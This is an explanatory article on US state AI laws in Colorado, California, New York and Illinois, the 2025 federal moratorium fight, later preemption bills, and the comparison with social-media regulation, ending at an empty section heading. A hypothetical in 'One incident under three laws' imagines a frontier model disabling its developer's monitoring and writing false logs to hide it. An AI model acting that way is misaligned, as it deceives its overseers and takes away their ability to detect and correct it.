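# US State AI Laws, the 2025 Federal Moratorium Fight and the Comparison with Social Media

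## What the state AI laws require and how they were changed

Since 2024, US states have passed laws on artificial intelligence, and the federal government has tried several times to override them. The best-known attempt, a moratorium, would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years without setting federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill on July 1, 2025. Both sides of the moratorium debate drew lessons from social media, where Congress passed few laws and states acted late and unevenly. Whether the same happens with AI depends a good deal on what the state laws contain, and several changed a lot between their first and last versions.

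States may legislate on AI, as on most subjects, unless federal law overrides their laws. This is called preemption, and it follows from the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Congress can bar states by statute from regulating a subject, and courts will also set aside a state law that conflicts with federal law or regulates a field that Congress has taken over completely. A milder version, floor preemption, sets a federal minimum that overrides weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in place. No general federal AI statute exists, so states have been free to pass different laws on the same subject. Critics call the result a patchwork, a term some defenders of state action accept.

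The disputed laws are of two kinds. The first governs automated decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview or a mortgage, and falls heavily on deployers, the businesses and agencies that use an AI system someone else may have built. The second addresses catastrophic risks and governs frontier developers, the few companies that train models using the most computing power. Colorado is the main example of the first kind, while California, New York and Illinois have the second. The laws in Colorado, California and New York changed in much the same way. Legislators wrote a duty to prevent harm, the governor objected, and the final law mostly requires disclosure.

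### Colorado

Colorado legislated first, in May 2024, when Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). The law applied to "high-risk" AI systems, those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions in education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. It targeted algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as race, age, sex or disability.

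The act's central requirement was that developers and deployers use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that met the act's more specific requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

A developer had to give deployers documentation on the training data, the system's known limitations and the testing for discrimination. A deployer had to run a risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI framework. It also had to complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks, then repeat it every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. A developer or deployer that learned a system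 had discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

Polis had doubts about the Colorado law from the start. He wrote to legislators that he was "concerned about the impact this law may have on an industry" important to the state, according to CompliancePoint's *Colorado Enacts AI Consumer Protections*, and urged them to reexamine it before it took effect on February 1, 2026. They first postponed it to June 30, 2026. By the time they replaced it, a federal court had blocked enforcement while a lawsuit went on, as Scace reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14, 2026. It covers decisions made on or after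 January 1, 2027.

Colorado's new act repeals and reenacts the whole part of the state code that held the 2024 rules. The new text does not require an impact assessment or a risk management program, and it imposes no duty of reasonable care. The law firms ArentFox Schiff, in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) read the act the same way, though published accounts conflict on whether the impact assessment survived.

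| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk management program and annual impact assessment | Deployers | Dropped |
| Report of discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers, within 90 days | Dropped |
| Public statement about high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
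| Documentation from developer to deployer | Yes | Kept, in shorter form |
| Notice to the consumer before the decision | Yes | Kept; a prominent public posting is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | The principal reasons, including the system's contribution | A description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Kept |
| Human review of an adverse decision | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, to the extent commercially reasonable |

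The 2026 act also narrows the law's scope by removing legal services from the list of covered fields. It applies only when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, whereas under the 2024 act the output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. The 2026 act also drops the general requirement that AI systems dealing with consumers disclose that they are AI.

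Under the 2024 act, an employer using a tool to score job applicants for interviews would have had to assess the tool for discrimination, reassess it every year, and give applicants rejected for a low score the principal reasons. The 2026 act doesn't require anyone to check beforehand whether the tool discriminates, for example by ranking women lower than men. The employer must post a notice that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must also send a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it, with instructions for finding out what kinds of data were used. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a person to review the decision. That reviewer must have the authority to override the result and may not simply default to the tool's output, which is a stricter definition of human review than the one in the 2024 act.

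Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies to the employer. In a discrimination suit, the new act divides fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share in the violation, and it generally voids contract clauses that shift one company's liability for its own discrimination onto the other. A vendor therefore has a reason to prevent its tool from discriminating in its intended use, even though the act imposes no duty of care toward consumers.

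Only the attorney general can enforce the act itself, with penalties that ArentFox Schiff put at up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a curable violation before the attorney general can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The Colorado General Assembly appropriated $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need four-tenths of one full-time employee. An office with that little staff time seems unlikely to find many violations on its own, so enforcement will probably depend on rejected applicants and borrowers who read their notices and complain.

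### California

California began with a strict bill on frontier AI models, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote and the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million, along with costly modifications of such models.

Before training a model, a developer would need a written safety protocol, protections against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would check compliance every year, and developers would report safety incidents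 to the attorney general within 72 hours.

For a violation that led to death, injury or property damage, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. On a $100 million training run, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and then $30 million. The final text required developers to take reasonable care. That does not fit the law firm Fisher Phillips's description of the bill as including strict liability, which means liability without any showing of carelessness.

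Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones, or more so, and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, so its strict standards would apply even to a large model's basic functions. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do.

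A year later to the day, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Goodwin (2025), a law firm, called it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation. The size threshold survived, which is surprising given the veto message. A frontier model is still one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and it instructed the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. But SB 53 applies to much the same companies as SB 1047, with different requirements.

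SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it handles ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models, its use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law has no shutdown requirement and does not ban the release of a dangerous model.

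"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

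The law also protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It forbids retaliation against these employees when they disclose a specific and substantial danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for a company's failure to follow its own framework. This is the main way the law affects safety practice. The state sets no limit on acceptable risk; the company writes its own commitments, and the attorney general can enforce them. A developer could respond by promising little. The framework must cover ten topics, and rivals and journalists can read it, which puts some pressure on developers to promise more, but how much is uncertain.

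SB 53 preempts city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers if they were adopted since the start of 2025. California thus overrode its own local governments to create a single standard, while asking the federal government to leave room for the states. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

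### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has two quite different versions. The one the legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It applied to companies that met a $100 million threshold for spending on computing. It barred them from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

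Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on December 19, 2025, but only after legislative leaders agreed to pass a second bill revising it, a New York custom known as a chapter amendment. Hochul had reportedly threatened either to replace the whole text with California's or to veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), before she and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

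The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the original article and replaces it with a text that closely follows SB 53, including the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue test and the ten framework topics. It removes the ban on deployment and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState also notes that the final act lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

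New York's act still differs from California's SB 53. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, words that California's act lacks. Large developers must file a statement disclosing their owners and pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the act. That office can write rules, including additional reporting requirements, while SB 53 gives California no equivalent general power. This power may eventually matter more than anything Hochul negotiated away, because the office can ask for new information without going back to the legislature.

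Illinois then passed a stricter law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. He presented it as a substitute for federal action, and the Daily Herald quoted him as saying, "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation." The act restores whistleblower protection and adopts New York's disclosure statement and fees. It also makes Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

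From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied and whether its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit covers only compliance, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass. Even so, it closes a gap in California's approach, where the attorney general has no routine way to learn that a developer is not following its own framework.

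Connecticut passed an AI law, Public Act 26-15, in 2026. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed letting private bodies approved by the state certify AI models and giving developers of certified models a defense against some injury lawsuits.

### One incident under three laws

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. Suppose that in March 2027 a large frontier developer discovers that its model, which is in use across the country, deceived it by disabling the company's monitoring during ordinary work and producing false logs to hide this. If no one was testing the model for such behavior and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, it is a critical safety incident in all three states. The other types of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, a loss of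 control that causes death or injury, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that causes death or injury.

| Law | Who must receive the report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
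| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If the company learns the facts at 9 a.m. on a Monday, its reports are due in New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. that Thursday, and in California by the Tuesday of the week after next. The 72-hour periods in New York and Illinois can begin before the company is sure an incident has occurred, because it only needs to have learned enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

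A company that failed to report to any of the three states would face combined penalties of at most $3 million for a first failure, or $7 million if it had violated each law before. Either amount is small for a business with revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clauses in all three acts refer only to large developers.

A company could write one report for all three states, because they ask for nearly the same things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether internal use was involved. A report finished within 72 hours would meet every deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, cites New York's shorter deadline in calling the act "another unique state standard", but for this duty the extra burden is mostly sending the report to four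 offices on the strictest schedule.

Developers would still legally have to file three separate reports, because none of the acts treats a filing in another state as compliance. The acts accept only a federal standard as a substitute. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are equivalent or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard then satisfies the state's reporting rule by doing so. New York has the same arrangement but also requires a copy of each federal report at the same time. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits, so developers would still have to file there if a federal rule covered only incident reports.

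## The case for a single federal rule and the defeat of the ten-year moratorium

Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws in 2025 feared that dozens of states would write different rules for the same products. *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) made the case for an override on the legal site Lawfare that May. By then, legislators had introduced about 1,000 AI bills in a little over four months, the great majority of them in the states.

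Much of the case for a single federal rule is that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a state that regulates training also affects what people in other states can buy. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-chaired a House task force on AI, called the technology "very clearly an interstate commerce issue". Supporters worry most about large states. Frazier and Thierer argued that because many leading models come from California, SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have let one state dictate AI development for the whole country.

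They also argued that differing rules favor big companies, which can afford lawyers in every state, over startups and open-source developers. Governor Polis made the same point when he signed Colorado's 2024 act, and asked Congress to preempt state laws like it. Vague terms add to legal costs. If ten states each require "reasonable care" in building a model, each state's courts will decide separately what that means.

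The argument about small firms applies much more to some state laws than to others. A startup that sells a résumé-screening tool in ten states could face ten versions of a Colorado-style law. The argument applies less to the frontier laws, which place their heavier duties on large companies.

Supporters tied their case to competition with China. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, warned against regulating as Europe or California does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" and asked for one light federal framework. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, replies in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that California's frontier law has been in force since January 2026 and the leading companies are still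 there. But less than a year under a law that mostly requires disclosure can't show what a law as strict as SB 1047 would have done.

### The 1990s precedent

Supporters of preemption also pointed to the 1990s, when the Clinton administration and Congress favored a light, national approach to internet commerce and a large American industry grew up under it. Frazier and Thierer offered two ways to take the same approach to AI. Congress could set a national standard and expressly override state rules that contradict it. If that proved too hard, it could pass a "learning period moratorium", an idea from the R Street Institute, the think tank where Thierer works. This would pause new AI regulations while Congress studied the subject, but existing consumer protection laws would still apply.

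The precedents that supporters cite are narrower than the moratorium Congress later considered. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing certain taxes on electronic commerce and internet access, but it left their other laws alone. A moratorium on rules for commercial human spaceflight, which Congress passed in 2004 and which expires in 2028, restrained federal regulators, not states. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 did override state barriers to competition, but as part of a large body of federal telecommunications law. None of these laws barred states from regulating a whole technology without federal rules to replace theirs. It is also unclear how much of the internet's growth came from light regulation, and critics blame the same policy for the later harms of social media.

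### The moratorium in the budget bill

House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts, which the House passed in May 2025. Section 43201(c) would have barred states and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that ease the deployment of AI, general laws that treat AI like comparable technology, and provisions that carry criminal penalties.

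Under that text, Colorado could still have sued an employer whose hiring tool discriminated against women, because ordinary discrimination law applies whatever tool the employer uses. But it could not have enforced a special duty to tell applicants about the tool. California could have passed SB 53 but could not have collected penalties under it until 2035.

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. The clause risked violating the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions out of such bills when they mainly concern policy other than the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. According to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, states would have had to observe a "temporary pause" on AI regulation to stay eligible for additional money from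 the federal broadband program. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that this version complied. A state could keep its AI laws by giving up the additional money, but that choice would have been hardest for states with many unconnected rural homes.

Opposition came from both parties. Inside Privacy reported that 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the proposal. Parents who blamed online services for their children's deaths also lobbied senators. One was Megan Garcia of Florida, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Garcia wrote that without federal action the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

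Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the Senate text would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety. Over the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with her that cut the pause to five years and exempted some state laws, including child safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of an artist's voice. The Associated Press article *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported critics' claim that the text would still have affected states' enforcement of AI rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A child safety law might therefore have failed that test despite being on the exempt list.

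On Monday night, June 30, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to strike the whole proposal. She said there were "problems with the language" of the compromise. On the Senate floor she argued more broadly that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes while the states had acted. "They're the ones that are protecting children in the virtual space," she said.

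Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had kept to it, and that Trump had called it terrific. He blamed its failure on opponents ranging from China to Governor Newsom. Brown and O'Brien pointed out that his list left out the many Republican state officials who had objected. After 4 a.m. on July 1, during a 27-hour session on amendments, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4.

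The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the idea. Cruz voted to strike the clause after the compromise collapsed, and the one senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the wider tax and budget bill. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. Republican leaders were trying to gather votes for the wider bill, which passed 51 to 50 with the vice president breaking the tie. They had little reason to fight for a clause that had lost its main Republican convert.

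The vote showed that the Senate would not pass a moratorium in that bill on the terms available that night. It didn't test whether senators would accept preemption together with a federal standard, because nobody offered them one, and it created no duty for any AI company. The opposition of 17 Republican governors is probably better evidence of resistance than the 99 votes, because the governors took their position while the proposal could still pass. Guthrie promised to try again, but outside reconciliation most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so any later attempt would need Democratic votes.

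### When Congress has preempted before

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, compared the moratorium with a century of earlier decisions about preempting state law. It found that Congress typically replaces the state laws it overrides with a federal rule and rarely takes over an entire policy area. It also identified a constitutional problem with the House moratorium. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors there. The moratorium had no such scheme, so states would have had grounds to challenge it.

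Airline deregulation is the closest thing to an exception in their history. In 1978 Congress loosened its own control over airlines and barred states from regulating rates, routes and services. But the federal government continued to regulate airspace and flight safety.

Vehicle emissions are a more typical case. California set the first limits in the early 1960s because of smog in Los Angeles. Carmakers first opposed the rules, then argued that California was a special case and other states didn't need to follow. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own rules. Congress authorized federal emissions rules in 1965. In 1967 it overrode state rules, with a waiver available only to California, which left carmakers with two standards, which they could accept, instead of many, which they could not.

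A single state's law can also provoke Congress to override it. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a bill that barred state labeling rules and set a far weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that Vermont's being an outlier does not fully explain this. Many people thought Vermont's rule was mistaken, because experts broadly agreed that the foods posed no additional risk. The rule also looked likely to spread, since about half the states had similar bills or ballot measures pending.

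By these standards, general preemption of state AI laws was not warranted in September 2025. Fu and Phillips-Robins cited a count by NYU's Center on Tech Policy, which found that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states had banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images. Seventeen had restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure, and sixteen had set up bodies to study AI. Only Colorado had passed a broad law with significant requirements for developers. The figure of 1,000 bills therefore overstates how much states regulate AI, since most bills fail and many of those that pass regulate very little.

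They thought the case for federal action was strongest for model development. It is a national business with large economies of scale, and judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes expertise that the federal government can gather more easily than 50 states. They suggested starting with transparency rules, and warned people who want preemption for speed that a single regulator can become a bottleneck, as critics say of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration.

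Laws passed since then weaken their conclusion in one area and strengthen it in another. Colorado, their best candidate for an outlier, has dropped most of the requirements that made it one. General preemption therefore looks less necessary for laws on automated decisions than it did in 2025.

Frontier models are different because three large states now have laws on them, and none did when Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote. New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California, which supports the fear that one large state can set the rules for others, though these rules mostly require disclosure. The three laws still conflict very little, and the largest difference so far is Illinois's audit requirement. Fu and Phillips-Robins say the best time for preemption is after conflicting state laws start to multiply but before they become entrenched. Frontier regulation may be approaching that point,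 and a federal frontier law is easier to justify now than when the Senate voted.

### Attempts after July 2025

The White House tried to put the ban into a defense bill late in 2025. When that failed, as Trahan recounts, it ordered the Justice Department to go after states with AI laws. Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14365, on December 11, 2025. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so this one works through federal agencies. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and the department later went to court against Colorado. The order also revived Cruz's approach by threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considers onerous.

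The order also directed David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, to help draft a preemption proposal for Congress, and the White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. In addition, the order directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful outputs, and the commission proposed its statement that July. Neither document has much force alone, because Congress would have to enact the framework and judges need not accept an agency's reading of its own statute.

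The most serious attempt in Congress was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives released on June 4, 2026. Unlike the moratorium, it included federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described public safety frameworks for developers with revenue above $500 million and liability of up to $1 million a day for violations. According to the legal research group LawAI, the draft would also have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and put it in charge of independent audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the draft's main definitions largely matched those in the state laws.

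The sponsors rewrote the draft after weeks of criticism and introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, the House *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The introduced bill treats state law quite differently from the draft.

| | June draft | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model | New obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models |
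| State powers it would leave alone | Regulation of the use or deployment of AI | Child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government procurement |
| Duration of the override | Three years | No end date |

The June draft would have preempted state laws well beyond those on frontier safety. An explanatory document from Trahan's office listed laws the draft would preempt, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The frontier acts in California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", but nothing in the bill distinguishes this from preemption. State attorneys general could still have enforced the new federal standards. Congress had taken a similar approach to nutrition labels, where states could enforce the federal rules but not change them.

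This did not satisfy the draft's critics. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum protections into a federal ceiling. Some Republicans also objected. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats were split between those who wanted a compromise and those who wanted sweeping regulation.

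The narrower July bill won over some opponents. The consumer group Public Knowledge now supports it, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill would also give the federal government stronger powers than those in any of the state acts. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development or deployment, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Defying the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

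But the sponsors had dropped the three-year limit, and Carson's group, ARI, objected that the bill would permanently restrict what states could do. Without a time limit, Congress doesn't have to review whether the federal rule works, and states that want it changed have to persuade Congress to reopen a law it has already passed.

Some supporters of the bill also worried about its effect on existing state laws. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes the preemption section as a bar on "new substantive obligations", which suggests that laws already passed might survive. Even so, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, one supporter asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. Illinois's audits begin in January 2028. If a federal law displaced them before the federal audit program was running, developers would temporarily have no outside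 audit.

H.R. 9925 went to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. The party leaders disagreed on whether Congress should act. Speaker Mike Johnson told AI companies to slow down on their own if they thought it necessary, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act immediately, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

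### After the midterms

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. Trahan interprets the result as a demand for AI rules and notes that voters in ten states chose limits on data centers in all but one of more than 40 local measures. The local votes are weak evidence about preemption, since a person can oppose a nearby data center and have no opinion on whether California or the federal government should regulate frontier models.

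In November, Trahan shifted her position and called for floor preemption, which would meet Carson's main objection by letting states go beyond the federal rule. She is also rewriting the FRONTIER Act to give independent evaluators access inside the largest AI companies, require reports of near misses, and let the government order specific corrections or pause a model when a developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. The current bill lapses when this Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

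Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as an opening for light regulation that both sides could accept. The administration wants to displace state laws, but the Democratic majority has little reason to do so without strong federal rules in return. If they fail to agree, the state laws stay in place unless courts block them. The New York, Illinois and new Colorado acts all take effect two days before the new Congress begins.

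## The case for state action from the record on social media

Opponents of preemption also appeal to the history of the internet, but they draw the opposite lesson. In their account, Congress shielded online platforms from lawsuits early, failed to act once the harms were known, and would repeat the mistake by blocking state AI laws. *A New Section 230* (Carson, 2025) made this argument about three months after the Senate struck the moratorium.

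Section 230, a 1996 federal provision, shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Carson argues that it rewarded platforms for toxic content and addictive products, and that preemption would give AI companies a similar shield. Once an industry has grown powerful with little accountability, he writes, "the political will to address its harms later will fail to materialize." He says this happened with Section 230 because much of the tech industry depended on it by the time lawmakers wanted to change it.

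Carson would accept a federal AI law that imposed enforceable duties of care and let states keep their authority over consumer protection and child welfare. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.

The argument has support on the right as well as the left. When Senator Blackburn, a conservative Republican, turned against the moratorium, she made much the same point about Congress's record as Carson, a Democrat. Republican-led states, including Utah, Texas, Florida and Ohio, have also passed many of the strictest laws on minors' use of social media.

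### What Congress did

Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York ruling that Prodigy, an online service that moderated its message boards, could be liable as the publisher of users' posts. The ruling gave services a reason not to moderate, because a service that moderated nothing would have been safer. Section 230 removed that incentive by providing that a platform is not treated as the publisher or speaker of what others post, whether or not it moderates. It also overrides inconsistent state law, so it limited what states could do about platforms from the start.

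Two years later, in 1998, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Most large platforms responded by setting 13 as their minimum age. The act doesn't protect children 13 or older, and it doesn't regulate how platforms design their feeds.

Congress passed no broad law on platforms' duties to minors in the following quarter century, but it did pass several narrow ones:

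- A 2018 law, known as FOSTA, removed Section 230's protection for some claims over sex trafficking and prostitution.
- The REPORT Act of 2024 made platforms report suspected child sex trafficking and online enticement of children.
- Another 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban, on national security grounds.
- The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes, after a victim's request.

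The main attempt at a broader law is KOSA, the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first introduced in 2022. It would impose a duty of care on platforms to prevent harms such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety in minors. In July 2024 the Senate passed it 91 to 3, in a package that would also have banned advertising targeted at minors. A House committee approved a weaker version that September, but House leaders never held a floor vote and the bill lapsed.

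The House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, on June 29, 2026. The vote was 267 to 117, only 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority that the procedure required. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the bill would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against harms including threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales. It contains no duty of care.

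If a platform kept recommending extreme dieting videos to a 14-year-old who then developed an eating disorder, KOSA's duty would cover the harm. The platform would have a much better defense under the House bill, which would require it to have policies on particular harms but impose no general duty to design a safe product. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, warned that the House bill could help companies defend themselves in the lawsuits they already face.

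The House bill lets states go further than its own requirements, an approach called floor preemption that the moratorium did not offer for AI. Its sponsors rewrote the preemption clause shortly before the vote. Representative Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who negotiated the change, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling" and said states could still pass and enforce their own duty of care.

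On August 5, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA as part of a package. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that the package would also require AI companies to offer "family accounts" through which parents could manage a child's use of chatbots. The vote sent KOSA to the Senate floor, but *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) noted that lawmakers would still have to settle their differences with the House. Neither bill has become law, and both lapse if the two chambers don't agree before this Congress ends in January.

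These votes count against the strongest form of Carson's claim. Large majorities in both chambers have voted for child safety bills, so political will did develop. But the chambers have been unable to agree on whether platforms should owe a duty of care, and the disagreement has continued for several years since the Senate first took up KOSA. For families, the result has been much the same as if Congress had lacked the will to act.

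### What the states did

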